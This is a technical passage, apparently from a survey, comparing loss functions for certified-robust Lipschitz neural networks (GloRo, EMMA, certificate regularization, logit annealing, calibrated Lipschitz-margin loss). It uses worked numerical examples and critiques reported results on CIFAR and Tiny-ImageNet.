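f_⊥ = max_{i≠j} ( f_i + (K_i + K_j)·ε ),

where K_i is a Lipschitz constant for the single score f_i. This is the highest value a rival could reach relative to the predicted class if the input moved by ε. When the extra class does not win, no rival can overtake, and the prediction is certified. A network built this way for radius ε/2 never assigns two different ordinary classes to inputs within ε of each other, because at least one of them gets the extra class.

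The sum K_i + K_j is conservative. If both constants are 1, it equals 2, and the example's certified radius would shrink from 0.57 to 0.40. An appendix to the paper replaces the sum with the pairwise constant K_ij, which is at most √2·L. With √2·L, the form that Brau and colleagues use, the extra score at ε = 36/255 is 2.2 + 0.20 = 2.40, which is below 3.0, so the input passes. At ε = 1 the extra score is 3.61, so the input fails by 0.61, which is again the hinge loss.

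Training needs no new machinery. The extra class is never the right answer, so Leino and colleagues add a zero for it to each label and minimise cross-entropy over all the scores, which in the example gives 0.73 at ε = 36/255 and 1.22 at ε = 1. They found that a second loss worked better. It follows TRADES, a form of adversarial training that weighs accuracy and robustness separately:

cross-entropy(f, y) + λ · D_KL(f̄ ‖ f).

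Here f̄ is the output with the extra class, f is the output without it, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In the printed order, the divergence is infinite because f gives the extra class zero probability. Reversing the arguments gives the finite value −ln(1 − p_⊥), where p_⊥ is the probability f̄ gives the extra class.

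When the extra score is included, the probability of the correct class is its ordinary probability times 1 − p_⊥. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so plain GloRo cross-entropy is the TRADES variant with λ = 1. In the example at ε = 1, the two terms are 0.43 and 0.79, for a total loss of 1.22. A larger λ shifts weight from accuracy to certification.

A large λ can make training reinforce wrong predictions. The second term rewards any prediction that beats the extra class, whether or not it is right, and Leino and colleagues state that the term assumes the predicted class is correct. Suppose the true class in the example is the one with score 2.2, so the network's prediction is wrong. The first term pushes the true score up, but the second pushes it down because it belongs to the runner-up. The net upward push is proportional to 1 − λ·p_⊥. At ε = 1, p_⊥ is 0.55, so λ = 1 cancels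 more than half of the correction, and with λ above 1.8 training lowers the true score.

In 2021, GloRo gave the best deterministic certificates on the usual benchmarks. On MNIST at ε = 1.58, it reached a CRA of 62.8%, compared with 47.9% for the best earlier method. A training pass through CIFAR-10 took 6.9 seconds, down from 47.5 with the earlier method, but GloRo needed 800 passes rather than 200. Its certificates hold only if K is a valid Lipschitz bound, and a later formal check found exploitable faults in the reference code.

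### Certificate regularization

GloRo was designed for soft-constrained networks. For hard-constrained ones, Singla and colleagues started from a different complaint, which is that cross-entropy stops widening the margin too early. Its push on the correct score is 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class, and this fades as p approaches 1 even if the network could still learn a larger margin. They therefore subtract the certified radius from the loss:

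cross-entropy − γ · max(0, M/√2).

The first version of the loss subtracted M/√2 for every input, without the maximum. Misclassified inputs, whose M is negative, then dominated training, and the certificates of correctly classified inputs stayed small. The maximum sets the term to zero for misclassified inputs.

For a correct prediction, the term pushes the correct score up and the runner-up down with a gradient of size γ/√2, however large the margin already is. In the example with γ = 0.5, the term adds 0.35 to the 0.35 from cross-entropy and lowers the loss from 0.43 to 0.14. The formula has no ε, so the user sets the term's strength through γ rather than a target radius.

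The term helps most at large radii. The term and the Householder activation together raised the CRA of a 15-layer network on CIFAR-10 by 5.81 percentage points at ε = 108/255 and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.29 points. These figures don't show how much of either change came from the term alone.

Lai and colleagues criticised the term in 2025, in an appendix to the paper that introduced the logit-annealing loss. They plot its gradient against p and find a jump at p = 0.5, where the term switches on. The loss surface they plot has a matching sharp edge, which they consider a source of unstable training. With more than two classes, the jump occurs where the correct class ties with its closest rival, which can be at a lower p. Kinks are common in neural networks, and the hinge loss has one too, but this one is odd because an input just on the right side of the decision boundary gets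 a stronger push than one just on the wrong side, which needs it more.

Their second objection is that easy inputs dominate. In their plot the gradient goes to minus infinity as p approaches 1, partly because it is plotted against p, which hardly changes while the margin grows from 4.6 to 6.9 (in the two-class case, from 0.99 to 0.999). The extra term's gradient with respect to the scores is constant. The objection still holds in a weaker form, because the gradient from cross-entropy shrinks. At p = 0.99, cross-entropy contributes 0.01 and the extra term, with γ = 0.5, contributes 0.35. As training goes on, a growing share of each batch's gradient comes from inputs that already have ample margin.

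The radii that Lai and colleagues measured on CIFAR-100 fit this account. Adding the term raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.275, about 7%, but it also raised the variance by 37% and made the distribution more skewed. Inputs with large radii gained disproportionately. No training margin exceeded 2.0 even with a larger γ, so strengthening the term did not keep increasing the margins.

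They also object that increasing the margin lowers the network's accuracy on unaltered images. The evidence for this is weaker. Singla and colleagues had reported that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by at most 0.56 percentage points across their architectures.

### EMMA

The hinge, the extra score in GloRo and the certificate term all act on the closest rival, which keeps changing when there are many classes. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, measured this under GloRo's TRADES loss. During the first 100 passes through the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet, the closest rival changed from one pass to the next for more than 30% of the images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. They compare this to whack-a-mole, because training pushes one rival down while another comes up.

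Their loss, EMMA (efficient margin maximization), shifts every rival, as Lipschitz-margin training does, but by an amount that depends on how far the network has already got with that rival. It first computes the radius at which the input is currently safe from class i,

κ_i = (f_y − f_i) / K_yi,

where y is the correct class and K_yi the pairwise constant. It then clips κ_i to the range from 0 to ε, calls the result ε_i, and minimises

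−ln [ e^(f_y) / (e^(f_y) + Σ_{i≠y} e^(f_i + ε_i·K_yi)) ].

If a rival class's logit is higher than the correct class's, it gets no shift, and the loss for that class is ordinary cross-entropy. If it is lower, but not by enough to certify ε, it gets exactly the shift that makes the two logits equal. If it is low enough to certify ε, it gets the full shift of ε·K_yi.

Suppose the example's last layer has perpendicular rows of length 1, so that every pairwise constant is √2. The current radii are then 0.57 for the runner-up and 1.77 for the third class. At ε = 36/255, both radii exceed ε, so EMMA gives the same loss as Lipschitz-margin training, 0.50. At ε = 1, EMMA adds 0.8 to the runner-up's logit, raising it to 3.0, and 1.41 to the third class's logit, raising it to 1.91, which gives a loss of 0.85.

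Training has to treat ε_i as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the shifted score of an uncertified rival would reduce to f_y, and the rival's own score would drop out of the gradient. With two classes, the loss is ln 2 for every input that is correctly classified but not yet certified, regardless of radius, so the training loss can stay flat while the gradient widens the margin and the certificates improve.

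The next table compares the losses on the example. The last three columns give the pushes at ε = 1, and γ is 0.5 for certificate regularization.

| Loss | Value at 36/255 | Value at 1 | Push on runner-up | Push on third class | Push on Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.05 | none |
| Hinge | 0 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 0.50 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.97 |
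| GloRo cross-entropy | 0.73 | 1.22 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| Certificate regularization | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.05 | none |
| EMMA | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

EMMA's push on the third class is about six times as strong as GloRo's, and its push on the Lipschitz bound is a little over half as strong as that of Lipschitz-margin training. The weaker push on the bound matters most early in training. When the network classifies an input correctly by only a small margin, ε_i is close to zero for the closest competing class, so that class adds almost no push on the bound.

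Brau and colleagues describe EMMA as an offset that depends on the runner-up, so that the loss applies the large radius only to the class that is close. In the original definition, however, each rival class has its own radius, and in the example the distant third class gets the larger shift. Implementing EMMA from the later summary would therefore produce a different loss.

Hu and colleagues also tried the fixed shift with pairwise constants and report that it limited the network more. To avoid underfitting, they had to weaken the data augmentation or train at a smaller ε, and the gap between accuracy and CRA then widened. They give no figures for this comparison, but they do for EMMA against the TRADES variant, on the same residual network at ε = 36/255.

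| Dataset | Classes | CRA, TRADES | CRA, EMMA | Accuracy, TRADES | Accuracy, EMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 66.2% | 66.3% | 79.6% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 37.3% | 37.8% | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 28.8% | 30.0% | 45.8% | 43.6% |

Another table in the paper lists 30.3% for EMMA on Tiny-ImageNet. The gain in CRA is modest but grows with the number of classes, as the whack-a-mole account predicts. On the two harder datasets, ordinary accuracy falls by two to four points, so a user who cares about both measures might not prefer EMMA.

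The training radius is a separate setting. Hu and colleagues increase it linearly from a tenth of the test radius to twice the test radius over the first half of training, then hold it constant. Lai and colleagues still used EMMA in 2025, alongside logit annealing. They set a target radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times their smallest test radius.

### The dynamic-margin loss

All of these losses except certificate regularization either compare the margin with a multiple of the Lipschitz bound or add that multiple to a score. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, divide by it instead. Their aim is to increase the distance from the input to the decision boundary, and finding that distance exactly would mean solving a hard optimisation problem for each input at each step. The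 pairwise certificate gives a lower bound in closed form:

R = min_{i≠y} (f_y − f_i) / K_yi.

The minimum involves only one rival at a time, so they replace it with a smooth version that involves all of them:

R_t = −(1/t) · ln Σ_{i≠y} e^(−t·(f_y − f_i)/K_yi).

R_t is at most R and at least R − ln(C − 1)/t, where C is the number of classes. The full loss is cross-entropy plus λ·g(R_t), where g is a decreasing function. The second term applies only to correctly classified inputs.

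The parameter t sets how the gradient divides among the rivals. In the example, R is 0.566. With t = 5, R_t is 0.565 and the runner-up gets 99.8% of the weight. With t = 1, R_t drops to 0.30 and the runner-up gets 77%. A low t spreads the gradient more evenly, as EMMA does, but understates the radius. With 200 classes and t = 5, R_t can fall short of R by as much as 1.06, far more than the usual test radius, so t has to rise with the number of classes for R_t to be meaningful as a distance.

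Rescaling the scores leaves R unchanged, so the new term can fall only if the certified radii grow, either because a margin widens or because the Lipschitz constant shrinks for a pair of classes whose scores are close. Pairs whose scores are far apart have little effect on the term, which is what Fazlyab and colleagues mean by regularizing along vulnerable directions. The cross-entropy term still favors larger scores. Restricting the new term to correctly classified inputs also reintroduces the switch seen in certificate regularization. The switch is sharper here because the value of the loss itself jumps when a prediction becomes correct, unless g is close to zero at a radius of zero.

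Dividing by K_yi makes the result sensitive to how tight that constant is, so Fazlyab and colleagues paired the loss with a better bound than the product of layer norms. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. For two weight matrices W and G with a ReLU between them, the first part is a purely linear map, ½GW, and the second has a Lipschitz constant of at most ½‖G‖·‖W‖. The total bound is

½‖GW‖ + ½‖G‖·‖W‖,

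which never exceeds the product bound ‖G‖·‖W‖. For the earlier pair of layers that undo each other, with a product bound of 4 and a true constant of 1, the new bound is 2.5. On their CIFAR-10 network the average pairwise constant fell from 93.5 to 11.3 when they switched to the deeper version of this bound. For a network with n layers it requires on the order of n² matrix norms instead of n, though a graphics processor can compute many of them at once.

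On CIFAR-10 at ε = 36/255, the method reached a CRA of 64.2%, compared with 58.4% for a GloRo network of similar size. On MNIST at ε = 1.58, it reached 63.4%. The paper lists GloRo at 50.1% and reports a gain of 7.5 points over the best earlier method, but Leino and colleagues had already reported 62.8% for GloRo with MaxMin activations, so the gain is only 0.6 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, the method did worse than GloRo, with a CRA of 18.0% against 22.4% and accuracy on unaltered images of 24.0% against 35.5%.

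Since the loss and the bound changed together, these figures do not show how much each contributed. Fazlyab and colleagues say the method is limited by the computation that pairwise constants require for very deep networks or many classes, and by the number of parameters that need tuning by hand.

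## The loss introduced with almost-orthogonal layers, and logit annealing

The AOL loss is named after the almost-orthogonal layer that Prach and Lampert published with it, but it contains no orthogonality term and works with any hard-constrained network. The user sets a target margin, and the loss falls toward zero soon after an input reaches it. The hinge loss becomes zero exactly at the target, while Lipschitz-margin training keeps increasing the margin well past it.

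The loss is

t · cross-entropy(y, softmax((s − u·y)/t)).

Here s is the list of scores and y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so the loss subtracts the offset u only from the correct class's score. It divides every score by the temperature t before the softmax, and multiplies the cross-entropy by t.

Subtracting u from the correct class's score has the same effect as adding u to every other score, as Tsuzuku and colleagues do. *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks* (Prach, 2025) renames the loss OffsetCrossEntropy and notes that it is the Lipschitz-margin loss at t = 1, so the temperature t is the only addition.

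### The gradient, the offset and the temperature

With two classes, the shifted probability of the correct class is

p = 1 / (1 + e^((u − M)/t)),

where M is the margin, and the loss is −t·ln p, or t·ln(1 + e^((u − M)/t)). The derivative of the logarithm with respect to M is −(1 − p)/t. The factor t in front cancels the 1/t, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is −(1 − p), and its size is simply 1 − p.

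Prach and Lampert used u = √2 and t = 1/4. The size of the gradient is then 0.97 at a margin of 0.5, 0.84 at 1, 0.5 at √2 and 0.09 at 2. They chose this temperature to keep the gradient close to 1 for every input with a margin below 0.5. The offset follows from the certificate. With L = 1, the certified radius is M/√2, so a margin of √2 certifies a radius of 1. For a target radius ε, the matching offset is √2·ε.

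Without the factor t, the gradient could reach 1/t, which is 4 at the published setting and 64 at t = 1/64. The factor keeps the maximum at 1, so a user can change the temperature without changing the size of the training steps. This matters for plain stochastic gradient descent, which Prach and Lampert used, but much less for Adam-type optimizers, because they rescale each gradient by its recent size.

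As t approaches 0, the loss approaches the hinge loss, max(0, u − M), so the temperature determines where the loss falls between the hinge and Lipschitz-margin training. The published setting is close to the hinge in the running example, where the scores are 3.0, 2.2 and 0.5. At a target radius of 1, the AOL loss is 0.64, compared with 0.61 for the hinge and 1.16 for Lipschitz-margin training. Its gradient lowers the runner-up's score with a magnitude of 0.92 and the third class's score with a magnitude of 0.001. At a target radius of 36/255, which the example already meets easily, the AOL loss is 0.02 and the Lipschitz-margin loss is 0.50.

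A low temperature also limits how far the number of classes shifts the target. Prach plots the loss for ten classes when all nine rivals have the same score. At a margin equal to the offset, the loss in this case is t·ln 10, which is 2.30 for t = 1, 0.58 for t = 1/4 and 0.14 for t = 1/16. With C classes and tied rivals, the push on the correct score falls to one half only at a margin of

u + t·ln(C − 1).

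For t = 1/4, that is 0.55 above the offset with ten classes and 1.15 above it with a hundred. For t = 1, the figures are 2.2 and 4.6. The logits of rival classes rarely tie, so these are upper limits, but they show why the same u and t can require larger margins on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

A very low temperature also has the hinge loss's drawback. Training lowers almost only the logit of the closest competing class, and Hu and colleagues found that this class keeps changing when there are many classes.

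The offset corresponds to a fixed radius only while L is fixed, so the loss does not suit a soft-constrained network on its own.

### The offset ablation on CIFAR-10

Prach and Lampert trained their smallest network with five offsets, each four times the one before, and scaled t in proportion. The third column gives the target radius for each offset.

| u | t | Target radius | Accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 | CRA at 1 |
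|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2/16 | 1/64 | 0.0625 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| √2/4 | 1/16 | 0.25 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| √2 | 1/4 | 1 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 55.0% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4√2 | 1 | 4 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 16√2 | 4 | 16 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

Accuracy on unaltered images falls at every step. CRA rises and then falls, and its peak moves to larger offsets as the test radius grows. The best target is always about two to four times the test radius. Because the steps are so coarse, the true optimum could be well above or below the best value tested.

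Small differences in the table mean little, because the same network with u = √2 and t = 1/4 also appears among the paper's main results with figures 0.4 to 0.8 percentage points lower. The 63.0% and 62.6% at 36/255 are therefore a tie. Between those two rows, the larger offset lowers accuracy by 7 points and raises CRA at 108/255 by almost 15, so the choice depends on which radius matters to the user.

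The target of 16 in the last row is out of reach for most pairs of images. Two random CIFAR-10 images are roughly 20 apart, and two images of different classes cannot both have a certified radius of more than half the distance between them. With two classes, the gradient at this setting is above 0.99 for every margin from 0 to 2, so a misclassified image affects the training update about as much as one that is already safe. Training then comes close to maximising the average margin, whatever the effect on hard images. This probably explains why the network classifies fewer than half the test images correctly but certifies most of those at a radius of 108/255.

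u and t changed in proportion, with a ratio of 5.7, so the loss curve was stretched but kept its shape. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the target margin but doesn't test how sharply the loss should fall around it.

The ablation also suggests that the choice of loss accounts for most of the AOL network's lead in the original comparison between layers. At 108/255, the largest AOL network had a CRA of 49.0%, against 35.5% for a network with SOC layers trained with certificate regularization. Prach acknowledges that the loss accounts for part of this lead. With u = √2/4 (second row of the table), the small AOL network scores 77.4%, 63.0%, 47.6% and 33.0% from unaltered images up to 108/255, and the SOC network scores 76.4%, 63.0%, 48.5% and 35.5%.

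Prach's later experiments used much smaller offsets. A comparison of seven layer types at radius 36/255 used an offset of 2√2·ε, about 0.40, where the extra factor of 2 was meant to help generalization. Still later experiments set both u and t to 1/4, which targets a radius only 25% above the test radius. An AOL network trained with the offset of 0.40 had a CRA of 60.6% at 36/255 but only 4.3% at radius 1. The architecture had also changed, but the drop at radius 1 is what one would expect from the ablation.

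### Logit annealing

Lai and colleagues kept the offset and the temperature and added one factor. Their logit-annealing loss is

−T · (1 − p)^β · ln p,

where T is the temperature and p is the shifted probability of the correct class, computed as in the AOL loss. They took the factor (1 − p)^β from the focal loss, which comes from object detection. It is close to 1 for inputs far below the target and close to 0 for inputs far above it, so it shrinks the loss on inputs that already have a large margin. With β = 0, the formula is the AOL loss.

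In the two-class case, the size of the gradient with respect to the margin is

(1 − p)^β · (1 − p + β·p·ln(1/p)).

At p = 0.9, the push from the AOL loss is still 0.1, compared with 0.000006 from the annealed loss with β = 5, the published value. The table compares the losses at several margins, again for two classes. Annealing has two columns because Lai and colleagues used two offsets, both with T = 0.75.

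| Margin | Certified radius | Cross-entropy | AOL loss | Annealing, offset 2 | Annealing, offset 2√2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 1.27 |
| 1.5 | 1.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.59 |

With an offset of 2, the logit annealing loss is surprisingly similar to the AOL loss at its published setting. The higher offset and temperature alone would keep the gradient large up to larger margins, but the annealing factor makes it fade earlier. The gradient magnitude falls to one half at a margin of about 1.27, compared with 1.41 for the AOL loss. The nominal offset of 2 therefore overstates the margin that the loss effectively encourages.

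The gradients of both losses therefore vanish on inputs with ample margin. Certificate regularization, the standard loss for the networks on which Lai and colleagues developed logit annealing, still produces a gradient on such inputs.

### Does limited capacity prevent large margins?

Lai and colleagues justify annealing on theoretical grounds. They argue that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every training input a large margin, so the loss should direct that capacity to the inputs that can still benefit.

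The argument uses the ramp loss, which is 1 for a margin of zero or less, falls in a straight line and reaches 0 at a margin of τ. It also uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can match random labels of +1 and −1 on a given set of n inputs. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average ramp loss on the training set is at least

P − 2R − 3·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

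where P is the network's probability of misclassifying a new input and R is the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses that the family can produce. A second result bounds R by L/τ times the average norm of the inputs. A small L makes R small, the argument goes, which raises the lower bound and makes large margins on all inputs impossible. The same then applies to certificate regularization, because its extra term equals the ramp loss minus 1 when γ is 1/τ and τ is the largest margin in the sample.

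The theorem is correct but does not support this conclusion, because low complexity alone does not limit the margins. It is a standard generalization bound with the terms rearranged. In the usual form, the error on new inputs is at most the training loss plus a complexity term. It follows that the training loss of a network from a simple family cannot be far below its error on new data. If such a network misclassifies half of all new images, its average ramp loss in training must be near one half or higher, but a network from the same family that misclassifies 5% could have a ramp loss near 0.05. Lai and colleagues treat P as fixed but unknown, although it depends on the network that training finds.

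The bound on R is also far too loose. CIFAR images have an average norm of roughly 14 after the mean colour is subtracted. With L = 1 and τ = 2, this gives a bound of about 7, but the complexity of a loss that lies between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1/2. Using 7 for R makes the theorem's lower bound negative, so it rules nothing out. More training images do not help, because the average norm stays the same.

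The bound also depends on L only through L/τ. A network with L = 10 and margins of 10 has the same bound as one with L = 1 and margins of 1, and both certify the same radius. Any limit on the network here comes from the size of the radius that the loss requires.

The experimental evidence for the capacity argument is Lai and colleagues' observation that no training margin exceeded 2.0 on CIFAR-100. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, tested the argument directly on CIFAR-10. They set the offset to √2, switched off data augmentation (the random crops and flips that vary the training images) and trained for 3,000 passes over the training set. A plain fully connected network of AOL layers reached almost perfect CRA on the training set at radius 1, so nearly all the training images had margins above √2. Its CRA on test images was much lower at every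 radius.

So a 1-Lipschitz network can give almost all of 50,000 images a large margin. The two findings don't strictly contradict each other. Lai and colleagues compared losses on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, and they trained their LipConvNet networks (small convolutional networks common in work on orthogonal layers) for only 200 passes. Prach and Lampert note that fitting the data this robustly seems to take very many passes. The ceiling of 2.0 may well come from the training recipe rather than from a limit of the networks.

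A year earlier, in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), the same two researchers had instead written that fitting the training data generally seemed the bigger challenge in such networks. They had designed an activation function that lets networks represent zigzag functions that MaxMin networks cannot, and they hoped the added flexibility would raise CRA. CRA at 36/255 was slightly higher in seven of nine comparisons, for example 63.0% instead of 62.2% for convex potential layers on CIFAR-10.

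Other results in Prach's thesis point to generalization as the main difficulty. A convolutional network of convex potential layers had a CRA at 36/255 of 93% on the CIFAR-10 training set but 62% on the test set. The thesis also describes a loss that divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant. With the constant at 0, the size of the scores no longer affects the loss, and a 1-Lipschitz architecture reached 93.2% accuracy on unaltered test images. With the constant at 0.1, the same architecture reached a CRA of 61.7%. Nobody has yet trained it to fit robustly and generalize at the same time, though it can do each separately.

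Augmentation, however, in effect enlarges the training set, which makes it harder to fit. When Prach and Lampert reduced the images to their 16 directions of greatest variation, a 1-Lipschitz network had a training CRA of 97% without augmentation and 64% with it. They caution that they have shown enough capacity only for the data now available, and they expect larger networks to help once there is far more data. The capacity argument could be right on ImageNet, which has over a million images, even though it fails on CIFAR-10.

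### The certified radii on CIFAR-100

Annealing may still help for a simpler reason. Training time is limited, and gradient from safe inputs is wasted. Lai and colleagues measured the distribution of certified radii under three losses on CIFAR-100.

| Loss | Median radius | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.258 | 0.073 | 1.21 |
| Cross-entropy with certificate regularization | 0.275 | 0.100 | 1.48 |
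| Logit annealing | 0.284 | 0.080 | 1.05 |

The medians evidently cover only correctly classified images. These networks misclassify about half the test set, so a median over all images would be close to zero.

Annealing raised the median certified radius by 10% over cross-entropy and increased the variance far less than certificate regularization did. The radii were also less skewed than with either alternative, so the gain did not come mainly from a few images with very large radii. The network trained with annealing certified more images than the other two at every radius up to about 0.6. In training, more images had margins between 0.4 and 0.8 than with cross-entropy.

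These figures support the loss as a whole but are weak evidence about the annealing factor, because cross-entropy also differs in having no offset and a temperature of 1. The table of gradients suggests that the offset accounts for most of the improvement. A median radius of 0.284 corresponds to a margin of about 0.4, where the gradient is more than 1.1 for annealing at either offset and about 0.4 for cross-entropy. The annealing factor starts to reduce the gradient only at considerably larger margins. With 100 classes, the margin must be larger still, because more competing classes make p smaller at any given margin. Lai and colleagues do not report results for annealing with β = 0, which is the AOL loss with the same offset and temperature and would isolate the factor's effect.

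### Choosing β, the temperature and the offset

The nearest substitute is their test of four values of β, on a ten-layer LipConvNet trained on CIFAR-100.

| Measure | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 5 | β = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.6% | 48.6% | 49.1% | 49.0% |
| CRA at 36/255 | 35.5% | 35.7% | 35.6% | 35.7% |
| CRA at 72/255 | 24.4% | 24.8% | 24.5% | 24.3% |
| CRA at 108/255 | 17.2% | 16.7% | 16.4% | 16.1% |

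The first three measures vary by about half a point or less and show no clear trend with β. Only CRA at 108/255 changes steadily, falling as β rises, as one would expect from a factor that reduces the gradient for inputs with large margins. Lai and colleagues list less consistent results at 108/255 among the limitations of their methods. A user who cares about large radii has reason to try β = 1 or the plain AOL loss.

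They chose a temperature of T = 0.75, an offset of 2 and β = 5 after trying four temperatures from 0.25 to 1, six offsets from 0.5 to 3 and the four values of β on this one architecture and dataset. To save computation, they did not tune again for other networks or datasets, and they say that more tuning might improve the results.

Lai and colleagues report that an implementation oversight led them to use the second offset, 2√2, instead of 2 in their further LipConvNet experiments. This raises the margin at which the push drops to one half from about 1.27 to 2.10, or from a radius of 0.9 to about 1.5. Reproducing those experiments requires the mistaken value. Their effective target also differs from that of the larger BRONet networks in the same paper, which matters when comparing the two.

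A fixed offset is not enough for BRONet because its first layer is soft-constrained. Lai and colleagues therefore also add EMMA's shifts, which grow with the bound, to the rival scores before applying the annealing loss. The network thus trains with two offsets, and the stated value of 2 gives only part of the margin that the loss requires.

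## The calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss

The calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss (CLL) adjusts both the offset and the temperature to the current Lipschitz bound K at every training step, so it also suits soft-constrained networks. Losch and colleagues designed it to correct two faults they saw in earlier margin losses: training points stay inside the margin as K shrinks, and the decision boundaries tend to be too smooth to fit the data.

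### Small scores in a softmax of fixed width

With two classes, an input whose certified radius is exactly ε has a margin of K·ε, where K is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the two scores. The softmax probability of its predicted class is 1/(1 + e^(−K·ε)), which falls as K shrinks.

Losch and colleagues show the consequence on two moons, a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. They made the gap between the crescents 0.3 wide, so a perfect classifier can certify every point at a radius of 0.15. With plain cross-entropy, K was about 176,000 and no points were certified. GloRo, whose extra "not certified" class gets a higher score as K grows, reduced K to 12.8. At the edge of the margin, K·ε was then 1.9 and the probability was 0.87. Some points stayed inside the margin, and CRA was 96.5%.

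As in Lipschitz-margin training, a smaller K lowers the loss on points that cannot reach the required radius. The probability at the margin's edge therefore depends on K's value at the end of training, whereas CLL fixes that probability in advance.

### Deriving the scale

The two-class form uses a single score f(x), positive for one class and negative for the other, with Lipschitz constant K. The label y is 1 or −1. Define

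r = y · f(x) / K.

r is the certified radius when the prediction is correct and is negative when the prediction is wrong. The √2 in the general formula does not appear because there is only one score. Rescaling f does not change r.

The next step gives the logistic function an adjustable width σ:

h(r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r/σ)).

Two positions and two probabilities determine σ. The positions are the edges of the margin, −ε and ε, and the user wants the function to equal p at the first and 1 − p at the second. Solving h(−ε) = p and h(ε) = 1 − p for the exponents gives

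−ε/σ = ln(p/(1 − p)) and ε/σ = ln((1 − p)/p).

Subtracting the first equation from the second and rearranging gives

σ = 2ε / [ln((1 − p)/p) − ln(p/(1 − p))] = ε / ln((1 − p)/p).

In the third step, CLL subtracts an offset of ε from r during training. This lowers the probability at a radius of ε from 1 − p to 0.5 and the probability on the decision boundary from 0.5 to p. Losch and colleagues remove the offset after training.

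Taking minus the logarithm of the probability and adding a small penalty on K gives the whole loss:

ln(1 + e^((ε − r)/σ)) + λ·K².

The two-class cross-entropy printed in the paper is missing the factor y in front of the first logarithm. An implementation that copied it literally would pull one of the two classes toward a probability of one half.

### Which p the published results use

For ε = 0.5 and p = 0.01, the formula gives ε/σ = ln 99 ≈ 4.60, so 1/σ ≈ 9.2. Losch and colleagues report 10.6. That value fits if each tail of the logistic function gets half of p, since ln(0.995/0.005) ≈ 5.29 and 5.29/0.5 ≈ 10.6. The same holds for ε = 1 and p = 0.025, where the printed formula gives 3.7 but putting half of p in each tail gives 4.4, the value they report.

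The rest of the evidence also supports the halved version. Losch and colleagues list 1/σ for 25 combinations of ε and p on Tiny-ImageNet, and all of them match the halved version to within 0.1. They also ran a sweep that goes up to p = 0.8, but the printed formula makes σ negative for any p above 0.5, which would reward wrong answers.

One exception is the setting for two small CIFAR-10 networks, which the paper lists as ε = 0.15, p = 0.15 and 1/σ = 11.6. The halved version would give 1/σ = 16.7. The printed formula gives 11.6, but so does the halved version with p = 0.3, so the listed p may be wrong.

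All values of p below follow the halved convention:

σ = ε / ln((1 − p/2)/(p/2)).

This convention is inferred from the reported constants, so anyone using the released code should confirm it there. Matching 1/σ is a safer way to reproduce a result than copying p.

### More than two classes

With several classes, CLL uses the radius that EMMA also computes for each rival i,

r_i = (f_y − f_i) / K_yi

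where y is the correct class and K_yi the pairwise constant. The correct class enters the softmax with the value −ε/σ, and each rival with ε/σ − r_i/σ. The loss, leaving out the penalty on K, is then

ln(1 + Σ_{i≠y} e^((2ε − r_i)/σ)).

The exponent contains 2ε where the two-class form has ε. Losch and colleagues say this encourages a margin of width 2ε, counting both sides of the boundary. But r_i is the distance on one side only, so the printed multiclass loss puts the halfway point at a certified radius of 2ε. With two classes, the probability at a radius of ε is p/2 rather than one half. Setting ε = 0.15 in effect trains for a radius of about 0.3, roughly twice the usual test radius of 0.141. Other losses also do best with a target well above the test radius, so the doubling may well help, but it makes ε in CLL hard to compare with the target radius in Lipschitz-margin training.

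The running example has scores of 3.0, 2.2 and 0.5 and pairwise constants of √2, so its two radii are 0.57 and 1.77. With ε = 1 and p = 0.01, the loss as printed is 7.6, but it would be 2.4 if the offset were only ε. In the printed version, the runner-up's score receives 99.8% of the gradient on the rival scores.

CLL also penalizes a loose Lipschitz bound. The loss depends on the margin divided by the upper bound on K, so if the bound is twice the network's real constant, this ratio is half what it would be with the real constant. Training can therefore lower the loss by tightening the bound, without making K small.

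### Slack and the constant of the loss

Suppose the input moves by a distance d. In the two-class form, r changes by at most d, because dividing f by K leaves a function with constant at most 1. The exponent then changes by at most d/σ. The function ln(1 + e^z) never has a slope above 1, so the loss also changes by at most d/σ. The classifier and the loss together thus have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever K is. (Losch and colleagues state the constant for the classifier followed by the logistic function. The probability itself changes at most a quarter as fast, since the steepest slope of a logistic function is 1/4.)

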